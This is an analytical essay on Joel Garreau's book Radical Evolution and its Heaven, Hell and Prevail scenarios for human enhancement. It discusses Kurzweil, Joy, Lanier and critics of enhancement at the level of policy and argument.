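# Joel Garreau's Heaven, Hell and Prevail scenarios for radical human enhancement

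## Joel Garreau and the argument of Radical Evolution

*Radical Evolution* is a 2005 book by the American journalist Joel Garreau about technologies that change human bodies and minds. Garreau argued that these technologies were improving exponentially and would begin to alter human nature within his readers' lifetimes. He described three ways this might turn out, which he named Heaven, Hell and Prevail, and presented them as stories rather than forecasts.

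Garreau, born in 1948, was a reporter and editor at The Washington Post for many years. His first well-known book, *The Nine Nations of North America* (1981), divided the continent into nine regions, each with its own economy and culture, whose boundaries mostly didn't follow official borders. *Edge City* (1991) described the clusters of offices and shopping malls that had grown up around suburban highways, and popularized the term "edge city". According to Arizona State University's profile *Joel Garreau*, he also worked as a scenario planner with Global Business Network, a consultancy that helped organizations prepare for several different futures. Both books described things that already existed but that few people had noticed. In *Radical Evolution*, Garreau took the same approach to things that mostly existed only in laboratories.

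### The quiet 1990s

The book grew out of Garreau's puzzlement that the microprocessor did not seem to have remade society as earlier technologies of its importance had. In the prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, he recalled that the Internet, the Web and the cell phone all spread within a few years in the 1990s, and that people argued over whether this was the biggest thing since the printing press or since fire. The railroad and the telegraph had created enterprises too large for any family to run, so hierarchical corporations took over from family firms, and the strains of industrial life produced Marxism and a century of conflict about it. But in the 1990s, the headlines he saw from his desk at the Post amounted to "peace, prosperity and Monica", a reference to Monica Lewinsky, the intern at the center of a White House sex scandal.

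Garreau answered that culture and values change more slowly than inventions do. The 1950s brought television, nuclear missiles, mainframe computers and mass-produced suburbs, but were socially placid. The upheaval came in the 1960s, helped by the contraceptive pill, synthetic drugs and the transistor. He saw the same sequence in the frivolous 1920s and the turbulent 1930s. If the 1990s resembled the 1950s, the upheaval was still to come. He had already made this case in an open letter to President George W. Bush on the website Edge. In *What Are the Pressing Scientific Issues for the Nation and the World*, Garreau (2003) urged the president to find an adviser who understood the change.

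Two pairs of decades are weak evidence for a rule of history, and a financial collapse caused much of the turmoil of the 1930s. The lag does explain how something important can happen in a calm decade. But Garreau didn't fix its length, so a believer can read any calm decade as a prelude to upheaval.

### GRIN and the turn inward

Garreau came to think that the coming upheaval would concern people more than computers. He grouped the technologies behind it as GRIN: genetic, robotic, information and nano. Nanotechnology means building with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Artificial intelligence falls under the robotic and information strands. He treated the four as one force because each speeds up the others. Nanotechnology and robotics, for example, combine in the proposed "nanobot", a machine the size of a blood cell that could search the body for disease.

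The prologue sets out three hypotheses about GRIN:

- The change follows an exponential curve.
- Nothing like it has happened before in human history.
- It is transforming human nature itself.

The second and third rest on a contrast that Garreau repeated for years afterwards. He argued that people had until then aimed their technologies outward at their surroundings, using fire and clothes to keep warm, farms to produce food and airplanes to travel long distances. Engineers, he said, were now trying to change people's memory, metabolism, personality and offspring. The distinction is rough, since Garreau counts antibiotics among the outward technologies even though they work inside the body. He thought the deliberate attempt to make healthy people better than healthy was new.

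Most of Garreau's evidence came from DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Former journalist who embedded with DARPA delivers 'Radical Evolution' seminar* (Bassett, 2016), an Army report on one of his talks, described him as embedded with the agency while he worked on the book. DARPA runs no laboratories of its own. In his chapter on the agency, *Be All You Can Be*, Garreau explained that it spent some 90 percent of its roughly $3 billion a year outside the federal government, mainly at universities and companies. About 140 managers chose the projects, and around 23 of them worked in the Defense Sciences Office, which handled most of the work on human enhancement. They looked for nearly impossible problems and cut funding when a team missed its milestones.

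Garreau's favorite case was Belle, an owl monkey at Duke University in North Carolina. Belle had learned a game in which she earned a drop of fruit juice by moving a joystick left or right to match a light. Researchers set probes thinner than sewing thread beside single neurons in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans movement. The signals went to two computers, one in the next room and one 600 miles away at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and each drove a robotic arm. Then the researchers disconnected the joystick. Belle kept playing, and both robotic arms copied the movements her own arm would have made.

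Garreau called her telekinetic, a slight exaggeration, since the commands traveled by wire and Internet. They traveled only one way, but Alan Rudolph, the DARPA manager responsible, wanted to send signals back, so that a pilot might directly sense what an aircraft's instruments detected.

At the University of California at Berkeley, the Army had a working prototype of a powered suit, or exoskeleton, that let a soldier carry 180 pounds as if they weighed 4.4. Rudolph wanted to combine the suit, which by itself looks like one more outward tool, with the work on Belle, so that it would be controlled by the wearer's brain instead of amplifying muscle movements. Michael Goldblatt, who ran the Defense Sciences Office, had a personal reason to hope for this. His daughter Gina had cerebral palsy and used a wheelchair, and he thought such a machine might let her walk.

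Joe Bielitzki, who managed the "metabolically dominant soldier" program, wanted to increase the number and efficiency of the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, in soldiers' muscles. He wanted a man who could do 80 pull-ups to be able to do 300, and to go three to five days without food by living off stored fat. His reasoning was logistical, since Special Forces troops burn 6,000 to 7,000 calories in a 14-hour day, and troops who never slept would need about 12,000, more than anyone can comfortably eat or carry.

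It is much less clear whether any of this alters human nature, and Garreau's own sources didn't agree that it would. Bielitzki doubted it, arguing that people's capacity to hold information had stayed the same. Rudolph, however, was funding research to change that capacity, through a chip to replace a damaged brain circuit that he expected could later improve memory in healthy people. Goldblatt told Garreau that fundamentally altering human nature "would be an unintended consequence". Gina Goldblatt, asked whether she looked forward to an implant, answered that her cerebral palsy was part of her. The biologist Bradley (2007), reviewing the book in *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, found no agreed definition of human nature in it. That makes the third hypothesis the hardest of the three to test, since a physical change, such as a soldier becoming able to do 300 pull-ups, doesn't by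 itself show that his nature has changed.

### The Curve in numbers

The first hypothesis is easier to state precisely. Garreau calls exponential technological change the Curve and models it on Moore's Law, the observation by Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Garreau used a doubling time of 18 months for the power of information technology, which gives ten doublings in 15 years, a gain of about a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024). Moore later put the doubling time for components at 24 months, which would give a gain of only about 180-fold over the same period. Bradley reports that, by Garreau's count, information technology had already doubled nearly thirty times, a gain of roughly a billionfold.

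Garreau also passed on a claim about change in general. Evolution is accelerating so fast, he wrote, that on some people's reckoning the last 20 years are a guide only to the next eight, and "by the same arithmetic" the last 50 only to the next 14. He didn't show the arithmetic, but it is possible to reconstruct it. Suppose the rate of change doubles every d years. Add up all the change over the past T years, and ask how many future years, t, will bring the same amount. The two totals are equal when

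2^(t/d) + 2^(−T/d) = 2

Putting in 20 and 8 gives a doubling time of about 10 years. Putting in 50 and 14 gives about 15. So the two remarks don't come from quite the same arithmetic, as a few trial values make plain:

| If the rate of change doubles every | the last 20 years equal the next | the last 50 years equal the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 8.1 years | 9.8 years |
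| 15 years | 10.2 years | 13.9 years |

The figures work as rough illustrations, and the equation supports the point behind them. Under steady doubling, the next doubling period brings at least as much change as any stretch of the past, however long. The table also shows that the people behind Garreau's figures assumed the world accelerates several times more slowly than its computers do. If change in general kept pace with Moore's Law, the next 18 months would bring as much change as the last half century, and nobody Garreau quotes in the prologue believed that.

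A deeper problem is that "change", unlike transistors, can't be counted. To extend the Curve beyond computing, Garreau listed the gaps between milestones, which the theologian Thompson (2007) quotes in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*: 400 million years to the first mammals, 150 million more to the first monkeys, and so on down to 1,800 years from the Roman Empire to the Industrial Age, 169 from there to the moon and 20 from the moon to the Information Age. The shrinking gaps depend on which events are listed, and recent events always look more numerous to people living among them. Bradley objected that Garreau evidently believed all four GRIN technologies follow the Curve, although objective data existed only for information technology.

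### A daughter comes home from law school

The prologue jumps ahead 15 years, to around 2020, to show what the Curve might mean for a family. A girl who was in second grade when the book came out has graduated summa cum laude from Ohio State and started at an elite law school. When she comes home for the holidays, her parents ask what her classmates are like. She says they are really smart, then stops because she doesn't know how to explain the rest.

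The daughter's classmates think faster and more inventively than anyone she has ever imagined. They get through a book in minutes and remember all of it. They are beautiful and muscular without much exercise. They talk about their "next lives", and one plans to get rich as a lawyer, then become a glassblower, then a surgeon working at the nanoscale. When a friend gashed her knee while jogging, the daughter wanted to rush her to the hospital, but the friend stared at the wound and concentrated, and the bleeding stopped within minutes. That friend has also had a vaccination against pain. The classmates share thoughts over any distance with no visible equipment, and they cock their heads oddly while information arrives wirelessly in their skulls. They can go a week without sleep and joke about throwing out their beds. They are polite when she can't follow the conversation, but they condescend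 to her when she protests that embedded technology isn't natural for humans.

They call themselves the Enhanced and call her a Natural, their word for someone who could upgrade but chooses not to, much as vegetarians choose not to eat meat. The Rest are people who lack the education or money to have that choice, and they fall further behind each year. In his 2003 letter, Garreau had warned that if the Enhanced were easy to recognize, the resulting conflict could make racial and religious differences look quaint.

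Several details in the scene came from DARPA programs Garreau had seen. Managers there told him about a drug that would block severe pain within ten seconds and keep working for 30 days, about soldiers who would make good decisions through a week without sleep, and about evidence that brain signals can trigger the body's own mechanisms for stopping bleeding. These were early results. The pain drug was still in animal tests, and the idea that people could learn to stop a hemorrhage by concentrating was an inference from the biology. The scene assumes that many unlikely projects succeed at about the same time and then reach the consumer market. Garreau presented it as a picture of what would follow if some of the funded engineering worked, and said explicitly that it wasn't a prediction.

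Over the holidays, the daughter has to write a paper on whether a Natural can give informed consent to anything involving an Enhanced, even a date. Consent is informed only if a person understands what she is agreeing to, and a Natural may have no idea how an Enhanced man thinks or what he can do. Contract law and criminal law rely on similar assumptions about what an ordinary person can understand. Garreau traced these assumptions to the Enlightenment principle that all people share a human nature, and the scene ends with the law students wondering whether that is still true.

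The law already handles large gaps in understanding, such as those between doctors and patients, by putting duties on the stronger party. It could try the same here. The harder problem is political. In *You’re not good enough!*, a July 2005 newspaper article, Garreau asked what happens to democracy if it is no longer clear that people are created equal. He also described a grade-school child who comes home in tears because his classmates' parents have bought enhancements for their children. The child's parents can tell him he is fine as he is, remortgage the house to keep up, or try to get the enhanced children thrown out. Nobody in this story is forced to use enhancements, but parents feel pressure because other families have bought them.

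### How a scenario works

Garreau called the law-school story a scenario in the technical sense of a plausible, internally consistent story about the future. Planners write several scenarios side by side to find out what they have been taking for granted. Peter Schwartz cofounded Global Business Network and, according to Edge's profile *Peter Schwartz*, used scenarios with corporations and governments to build strategies for an uncertain world. The publisher's account of his book *The Art of the Long View* credits the techniques to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Planners still use scenarios, and Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, recommend the method for times of geopolitical conflict and technological disruption.

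To build a scenario, planners first identify what will happen in every version of the future, which they call predetermined elements. A country's supply of 20-year-old workers two decades from now is a typical example, because most of them have already been born. Planners then identify critical uncertainties, which matter just as much but could go either way, and each scenario resolves them differently. One uncertainty Garreau listed in *Prevail*, the book's sixth chapter, is whether the Curve will keep accelerating smoothly or could slow down, reverse or stop.

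Every scenario also rests on embedded assumptions, beliefs that its holders can't prove and may not know they have. Garreau looked for them by listening for somebody in the room to say "Oh, that can't happen". The planner then asks what early signs would show that the assumption was failing. For example, Moore's Law running into physical limits would be a sign against the futures that depend on the Curve.

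Garreau thought it "dangerously wrong" to assign probabilities to scenarios and ignore the ones that seem unlikely, because improbable events, such as Pearl Harbor, do the most damage. This is a good reason not to ignore unlikely scenarios, but a weaker reason not to assign probabilities, since someone who gives a catastrophe a 2 percent chance can still take it very seriously. Without probabilities, it is also hard to prove any one scenario wrong, because Garreau held that the real future usually turns out to be a mixture of them all. The warning signs are the part of his method that readers can check against events.

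Garreau built the book around three scenarios and gave each a spokesman. In Heaven, represented by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, technology conquers disease and even death, and something far greater replaces humanity within two generations. In Hell, which the computer scientist Bill Joy feared, the same technology destroys humanity within about 25 years. In Prevail, represented by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, technology may advance rapidly, but people keep choosing how to use it and muddle through.

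## Heaven and Hell: the futures of Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy

Heaven and Hell begin with the same forecast about computers. In a March 2000 article for the Post, *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, Garreau wrote that Bill Joy found it credible that computers would be a million times more powerful by 2030. This was five years before *Radical Evolution*. At the rate Garreau gives for Moore's Law, computing power doubles 20 times in 30 years, an increase of just over a millionfold. Ray Kurzweil expected similar growth and welcomed it. Joy traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil at a conference in 1998.

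### Kurzweil's Heaven

Kurzweil invented the flatbed scanner, as well as one device that recognizes printed characters and another that turns text into speech. Thompson, citing the Heaven chapter, writes that Kurzweil plans to live for a thousand years.

He argues that computing power grows exponentially because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. If this continues, machines will eventually match people at general reasoning, including the reasoning needed to design machines. They can then build better machines without waiting for human engineers, and each round takes less time. The result is the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or foresee events. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reviewed Garreau's book in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind*, quotes its prediction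 that such an intelligence will arrive "before 2030".

Biologists have traditionally tested a limited number of molecules in slow, expensive laboratory experiments. As Gefen (2026) explains in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, Kurzweil thinks AI can scan millions of possibilities, pick out drug targets and simulate how the body will respond, so that medicine speeds up as computing did. This is the most attractive part of his case, because it doesn't require anyone to know today what the cure for aging will be, only that the search for one keeps getting faster.

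Finally, people merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade, and that by 2045 people will increase their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains directly to the cloud. The year 2045 is 40 years after Garreau's book, which fits the "two generations" of the Heaven scenario. In 1999, Kurzweil had already predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2029, and he still held to that date in September 2026, according to the Hungarian site itmania.hu.

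Kurzweil sees Heaven as growth, though Garreau's short version, in which something grander replaces humanity, makes it sound like a takeover. In his own summary of the book, Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil writes that AI "is not an alien invasion" and places it in a line of tools that began when a hominid picked up a stick to reach a higher branch. On this view, nobody has to decide to stop being human, since each step looks like better medicine or a better phone. But if a mind becomes a million times more powerful by adding machinery, the biological part supplies only about a millionth of its power. It is hard to see why that part would stay in charge, or why the result would still be the same person.

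Kurzweil expects people who look after their health to reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035, and by July 2026 he was naming 2032. At that point, medicine adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. He also describes it as the point when a person's risk of dying stops rising with age. People would still die of accidents, violence and infections.

If someone's yearly risk of dying stays fixed at p, they will live about 1/p more years on average. An American man of 78, Kurzweil's age, has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, so freezing his risk there would give him about 20 more years on average, instead of about nine. To average a thousand years, he would need a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, roughly that of a young adult, so medicine would have to reverse his aging as well as stop it. Kurzweil argues that the extra years would leave time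 for better treatments to be developed, and Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports his claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already be alive.

Gefen found scientists intrigued but far from convinced. Most of the relevant work is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and much of it aims at particular diseases of old age. An AI system may design a drug in an afternoon, but researchers still have to wait years to see whether the people who take it age more slowly, and faster computers can't remove that delay. This makes 2032 a much less plausible date than the argument's general direction suggests.

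### Joy's Hell

Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a leading maker of the computers behind the Web. The Internet pioneer Stewart Brand told Garreau that Joy was "the adult in the room". Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which appeared in Wired in April 2000, therefore got more attention than the same warning would have from a known critic of technology. Joy was horrified to find himself agreeing with a central argument of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that advanced technology threatens the human species.

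The essay concerns genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and Joy worried most about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus, microscopic machine or robot that can copy itself may keep spreading after its maker loses control of it. Joy compared recalling such a thing to eradicating every mosquito, with the added trouble that the survivors mutate and become immune.

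Nuclear weapons are also hard to build, so for decades only states had them. Joy expected the new technologies to be cheap and widely available, and feared "rogue individuals" more than rogue states. A made-up example shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each person able to start a lethal plague has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. With ten such people, the yearly chance that at least one of them acts is about 0.001 percent. With a million, it is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. The risk rises only because technology has given more people the same power.

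Joy also thought that markets would move society toward this point without anyone intending it. Each advance promises large profits and real benefits, and people living through the changes find it hard to see where they lead as a whole.

Joy's remedy was relinquishment, or "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", a phrase Thompson quotes from Garreau's Hell chapter. His precedent was the decision by the United States, and later many other countries, to give up biological weapons, and he wanted scientists to refuse dangerous work as a matter of professional ethics. The chapter also presents the precautionary principle, the rule that people shouldn't create something new unless they are reasonably certain that nothing awful will result. This rule is far more sweeping than giving up a few lines of research, and hardly any important invention would have satisfied it.

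Even the narrower proposal is difficult, because research that explains how a virus spreads also helps people make vaccines, and a government that stops such research can't be sure that others have. When Garreau asked Joy in 2000 how he personally would stop the process, Joy began talking about Sun's efforts to be an ethical innovator and then gave up, saying, "I'm trailing off here."

In Garreau's 2000 article, Joy suggested that something like extinction could come within two generations. Garreau's book shortens that to 25 years, or about 2030.

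In October 2005, a few months after the book came out, Kurzweil and Joy, the spokesmen for Heaven and Hell, wrote an article together in The New York Times. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) objected to the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 million people. The US Department of Health and Human Services had put the genome in a public database to help researchers understand how such viruses evolve. Kurzweil and Joy proposed international agreements to limit such publications and a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against biological viruses, as quoted by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. Limiting publication was relinquishment at its most practical, since it concerned one identifiable recipe, and Kurzweil supported it. But the genome was already public, and published information is hard to recall.

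### When enhancement works

The Hell chapter also features people who worried about what enhancement would do to human dignity even if it worked as promised and led to no accident or attack. Bostrom's review lists the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics.

Fukuyama's version, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), is political. He argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, so changing that nature puts equality at risk. McKibben and Kass were more concerned with what makes a life meaningful. McKibben, a runner, asked in *Enough* (2003) what finishing a marathon would mean to someone whose parents had bought the genes for it. Kass similarly worried that athletes' achievements seem less their own when they take drugs.

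Critics of enhancement usually accept treatment for the sick, so they need a line between treatment and enhancement. In *Remaking Ourselves*, a review of the book, the futurist Cascio (2006), whom Garreau had consulted about it, notes that supporters find this line fuzzy because natural abilities vary so widely. The political scientist Charles Rubin (2006), in *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, pointed out a problem for the supporters, who like to begin with disabled people, as Garreau does with Michael Goldblatt's daughter, even though calling something a disability assumes a norm of health. Rubin's example is the writer Michael Chorost, who lost his hearing and got a cochlear implant, a device that sends sound signals directly to the auditory nerve. Chorost considered himself a cyborg, yet he was happy to hear almost normally and didn't complain that he couldn't hear the high notes dogs hear.

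Rubin concluded that such a norm could also be a reason to refuse some technologies. It could, but it isn't decisive, because vaccines give healthy people an immunity they wouldn't naturally have, and few people think this violates their dignity. Fukuyama's argument is stronger because it identifies a specific harm, unequal standing, that could follow even if every enhancement were good for the person who got it.

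### A future on rails

Garreau sees both Kurzweil and Joy as technological determinists, who believe that technology drives history and leaves little room for human choice. Both men predict humanity's future from a curve of technical progress and treat it, in Thompson's summary, as an unstoppable force of nature that continues evolution. In his Prevail chapter, Garreau describes the positions of Kurzweil, Joy and Jaron Lanier as a triangle. Lanier rejects the other two's belief that the result is preordained, so his position isn't a midpoint between optimism and pessimism.

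The label "determinist" fits neither man perfectly. Joy proposed relinquishment and wrote that "the last chance to assert control" was approaching, both of which make sense only if people still had some control. Kurzweil's support for limits on publishing genomes suggests that he also thought policy could change the outcome. In both views, the curve of technological change determines the future unless people do something drastic soon. Both leave out the ordinary, continuous adjustment by which societies usually deal with new technology.

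That adjustment is the subject of a reply to Joy by John Seely Brown, a former director of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) argued that technology and society shape each other, and that forecasters who look only at the technology have tunnel vision. In 1940, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted nuclear-powered cars and homes, and dismissed the unsolved problems as "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. Costs, protests, regulation and technical trouble had kept the number running to about 100 when Brown and Duguid wrote.

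Brown and Duguid found the same mistake in Thomas Malthus, the economist who predicted in 1798 that population would outrun food. Malthus assumed that population doubles every 25 years, which would produce a 256-fold increase over two centuries, while food supplies would grow only ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. They added that Malthus's mistaken reasoning helped justify harsh laws against the English poor, and they feared that exaggerating new threats could likewise make civil liberties seem dispensable.

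Genetically modified crops were their best recent case. In the late 1990s, both supporters and opponents thought the crops were unstoppable. Then European regulators, Indian protesters and wary consumers intervened. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, but had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with the food crops that StarLink contaminated.

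Brown and Duguid argued that nothing replicates itself in isolation. An invasive seaweed spread across the Mediterranean floor because it found a suitable place with no predators. Artificial replicators would be fragile at first and would depend on conditions that people can alter. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and human hosts can organize against it, spreading countermeasures through the same networks that spread the threat.

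This is a convincing answer to the idea that the future is fixed, but it is less convincing against Joy's lone attacker. Seed companies had to stop when customers refused their products, but a terrorist doesn't need customers. A virus can also be catastrophic without exterminating its hosts, as the 1918 pandemic showed. If defenses defeated 99 of every 100 attempts in the made-up example above, the yearly risk would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent, but the risk over Garreau's 25 years would still be about 22 percent. Brown and Duguid accepted that new technologies might do great damage, but denied that it was a small step from there to the end of humanity, and Joy offered little evidence that it was.

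### What the scenarios leave out

Bostrom found Garreau's scenarios poorly separated and thought it unclear whether all of them are distinct possibilities. Besides Heaven, Hell and Prevail, the book has Curve and Singularity scenarios, which look more like stages on the way to the others. Reviewers' differing accounts of Heaven support his criticism. Bostrom understood it as a future in which good things happen more or less by themselves, while Cascio understood it as one in which people generally make the right choices, which sounds a lot like Prevail.

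The three main scenarios are easier to tell apart as answers to two questions, whether people steer and whether things go well:

| | Things go well | Things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| People steer very little | Heaven | Hell |
| People steer a great deal | Prevail | No scenario |

Bostrom also complained that Hell mixes threats to human survival with threats to human dignity, which need different remedies. Limits on publishing dangerous genomes could help prevent a plague, but addressing Kass's fear that people will lose something essential would take other measures, such as a ban on buying genes for one's children. Garreau's early warning sign for Hell, events "destroying large chunks of the human race or the biosphere", doesn't cover that loss either, so a world of healthy, brilliant, long-lived people who had suffered it would count as Heaven.

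Bostrom favored enhancement, and Garreau discusses him in a later chapter as one of its advocates. Rubin distrusted the whole movement but arrived at a similar point. He objected that in Garreau's scheme "Hell is a result of failure", meaning that the technologies malfunction or get out of control, while Heaven is what happens when they succeed. He wrote that Garreau gave little attention to the possibility that success might itself be hellish. At the end of his essay in The New Atlantis, Rubin described how that could happen. People who can satisfy almost any desire will invent new ones, envy those who have more, and sometimes want to dominate others for its own sake. A rule against harming others won't restrain them if the enhanced no longer regard the unenhanced as equals.

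The charge is too strong as a description of the whole book. Garreau gave space in the Hell chapter to Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben, who worry about what happens if enhancement succeeds. In the law-school scene, every enhancement works, and the unenhanced daughter becomes a second-class person among polite classmates. Rubin also mentioned Garreau's hint that Naturals shouldn't expect much consideration, and he called Garreau "a model of probity" compared with two more enthusiastic authors he was reviewing.

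But the charge holds for the scenarios themselves. The law-school story comes before them and isn't part of any of them. The unhappiness in it comes from choices that families make freely and for understandable reasons, so it belongs in the empty corner of the table. Thompson wanted a chapter called "Flounder" for something like that corner, because he thought people who are free to shape their future will often do so selfishly.

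## Prevail: the case that people shape the outcome, and Garreau's later work on it

In his chapter on Prevail, Garreau finds two principles in every version of the scenario. The first is that humans have an "uncanny history of muddling through" to futures that had seemed out of reach. The second is that they manage this because ordinary people, facing overwhelming odds, rise to the occasion when that is the right thing to do. Garreau's example is the British "nation of shopkeepers" that defied Nazi Germany.

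Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and composer whose company was the first to supply laboratories with virtual-reality equipment, adds two principles. The first is that exponential growth in technology doesn't determine its effect on society, which people can still shape in largely unpredictable ways. The second is that success means stronger links between humans, not between transistors. Lanier expects that if people ever go beyond present human nature, many of them will do it together.

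Garreau finds the Prevail spirit mostly in stories. He picks Huckleberry Finn over Hercules and Davy Crockett, who were larger than life before their greatest tests. Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is a sin, and writes a letter to turn him in. Then he remembers Jim's kindness, decides he would rather go to hell, and tears the letter up.

Stories like this show what people admire, but they are a poor guide to how often courage works, because people seldom tell stories about those who act bravely and fail. The British shopkeepers also had the support of a navy, an empire and, later in the war, the Soviet Union and the United States.

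### Off the line between Heaven and Hell

Lanier agrees with Kurzweil that people probably can't wish radical change away, and with Joy that the Curve could bring mortal danger. Thompson calls Prevail "middle-of-the-road", a reading Garreau rejected in the book and again ten years later. At a midpoint between Heaven and Hell, technology would still decide the outcome, though the outcome would be mediocre. Garreau writes that a graph of Lanier's future would show "fits and starts, hiccups and coughs, reverses and loops".

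Garreau expects even Prevail to involve radical change. He lists few predetermined elements for it and treats the uncertainty as a strength. Almost any course of events could count as Prevail if he did not also require people to succeed, in practical ways, in slowing changes they dislike or speeding up ones they want. Protests that merely push the work from North America to Asia don't count.

### Lanier's ramp

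When Lanier was 11, a fault in the local phone system joined all the lines for one night, and he heard hundreds of children talking to each other. He was a lonely boy living in a small New Mexico town, and his mother had died in a car accident two years before. He told Garreau that all his later work was an attempt to find "the connection I lost".

That history helps explain how he measures progress. He says people have usually measured it either by technology and wealth, from fire and the wheel onward, or by morality, from the Ten Commandments onward. He calls each measure a ramp because he doesn't assume that either rises exponentially, and he finds fault with both.

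The technical ramp is based on things that are easy to measure, such as the falling price of chips. Lanier asks whether cheaper chips make anyone smarter. The US Constitution must be remarkably sophisticated to have worked since the days of horse-drawn transport, but there is no unit for measuring that sophistication.

Lanier believes in moral progress too, and pictures it as a widening circle that each person draws around everyone he or she cares about. It is hard to know how far to widen the circle. Someone who refuses to harm any living thing, including bacteria and the insects in flour, will starve. People who build a utopia on everyone loving the same good end up imposing their own idea of goodness on others, which can lead to holy wars.

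Lanier chooses a connectivity ramp, which starts with spoken language and climbs through writing, drama, printing and the telephone to the Internet. Along it, the ways people connect grow in number, quality, variety and complexity, and people become closer without becoming alike. He thinks the ramp can keep rising because people had the ability to read before writing existed, and they may have other abilities they haven't yet found a use for. People who lived before writing had the same brains as people now, so a baby from that time would learn to read if it grew up today.

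He thought shared virtual worlds were tapping one of them. Small children are all-powerful but alone in their fantasy world, and they have to leave it for a real one in which they are weak but have company. In a shared virtual world, a child can make a 200-foot giraffe out of sapphires, and other people can see it.

Enhancement is compatible with this view. Giant cuttlefish signal to each other with moving patterns on their skin, and Lanier would like wings that could do the same. Garreau asked whether a Natural could connect with an Enhanced person who had such wings. Lanier thought so, if both made the effort. His answer is more hopeful than the law-school scene, where the daughter's classmates have little reason to make that effort.

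Lanier recommends his ramp partly because it rests on "a real measurable achievement", namely people understanding each other. But according to Garreau, Lanier also thinks that anything people can measure can't be very complex, and understanding another person is about as complex as anything gets. Historians can count telephones and letters, but measuring whether the people who used them understood each other is as hard as measuring the sophistication of the Constitution.

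### Games without an end

Lanier also borrows from James Carse, a scholar of religion who published *Finite and Infinite Games* in 1986. People play a finite game, such as an election or a battle, to win. It has fixed rules and an end, and the players try to control what happens. People play an infinite game to keep playing. They enjoy surprises and change the rules as they go.

Lanier sees Heaven and Hell as finite games because each has a known ending, and he told Garreau that either would be "a profoundly dull and unheroic outcome". Connecting people suits an infinite game much better, since nobody ever finishes understanding everyone else. Carse's distinction between the two kinds of game gives people a reason to prefer Prevail to Heaven, but an infinite game still stops if the players die, and the distinction doesn't make Joy's plague any less likely.

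Lanier is less worried about brain implants than about people who treat computers as intelligent. Callers to an airline's automated reservation line learn which words it recognizes and keep to those. People arrange their finances to score well with a crude credit-rating program, and students learn what earns marks from a test-scoring machine. Each time, the person adapts, because people are more flexible than software, which makes the software seem cleverer than it is. Lanier called this "slow suicide through nerdification" because he thinks people who do it for long enough make themselves stupid.

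The airline example is dated, since current language models can follow almost anything a caller says. That makes it even easier to treat a machine as a person, which was Lanier's underlying worry. In "There Is No A.I.", a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, he argued that people should think of AI as a tool and a new way of combining what many humans have made, not as a creature.

### Swarms

Lanier said the test of connection was interesting group behavior, and Garreau found some among young people with cell phones. In the early 2000s, they had begun "swarming", or gathering without a plan or a leader. Somebody at a good party called a few friends, the friends passed the word on, and a crowd soon formed. In the Philippines, swarming helped drive President Joseph Estrada, whose opponents accused him of massive corruption, out of office in 2001. Office workers in Manila got a message when a rally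 was starting, took the elevator down to the street, screamed a little and went back to work.

Swarmers at a Washington nightclub told Garreau they no longer fixed a time and place to meet, because anyone could call to say they were 15 minutes away. They had also noticed drawbacks. Bernardo Issel, a writer, said he was more likely to have superficial encounters because he could always leave for another event where he might meet the love of his life. Anna Boyarsky, a 21-year-old intern, thought the sign of true love was somebody turning off their phone for you.

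The phones clearly gave people more connections and new kinds of connection. Issel complains that the connections were worse, and Lanier has no rule for weighing quantity against quality. Lanier's ramp also doesn't distinguish good purposes from bad ones. Howard Rheingold, who admired swarming and wrote a book about it, noted that some early users were coordinating terrorist attacks.

### A faith without a path

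Garreau admits he can prove little of this. He writes that Prevail is "driven by a faith in human cussedness" and doesn't say how people will get there. He concedes that mean-spirited readers may say it expects one very large miracle, while sympathetic ones may see millions of small ones. He adds that Heaven and Hell also rest on faith that enough logic and evidence can reliably project human destiny. That is fair, but it doesn't make Prevail better supported than the other two. Kurzweil and Joy each describe a mechanism that critics can attack step by step, whereas Garreau offers a record of past escapes.

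Thompson thought Garreau had too much faith in people. He agreed that they are free and partly make their own nature, but said they tend to make self-centered decisions, which he considered both a matter of sin and an established fact. His best example, which doesn't depend on theology, is DARPA, the military agency from which Garreau took many of his cases. The people there who chose which abilities to develop were trying to build better soldiers, not deciding on humanity's behalf what it should become. Besides "Flounder", Thompson wanted a chapter called "Limit" to balance the one Garreau called "Transcend".

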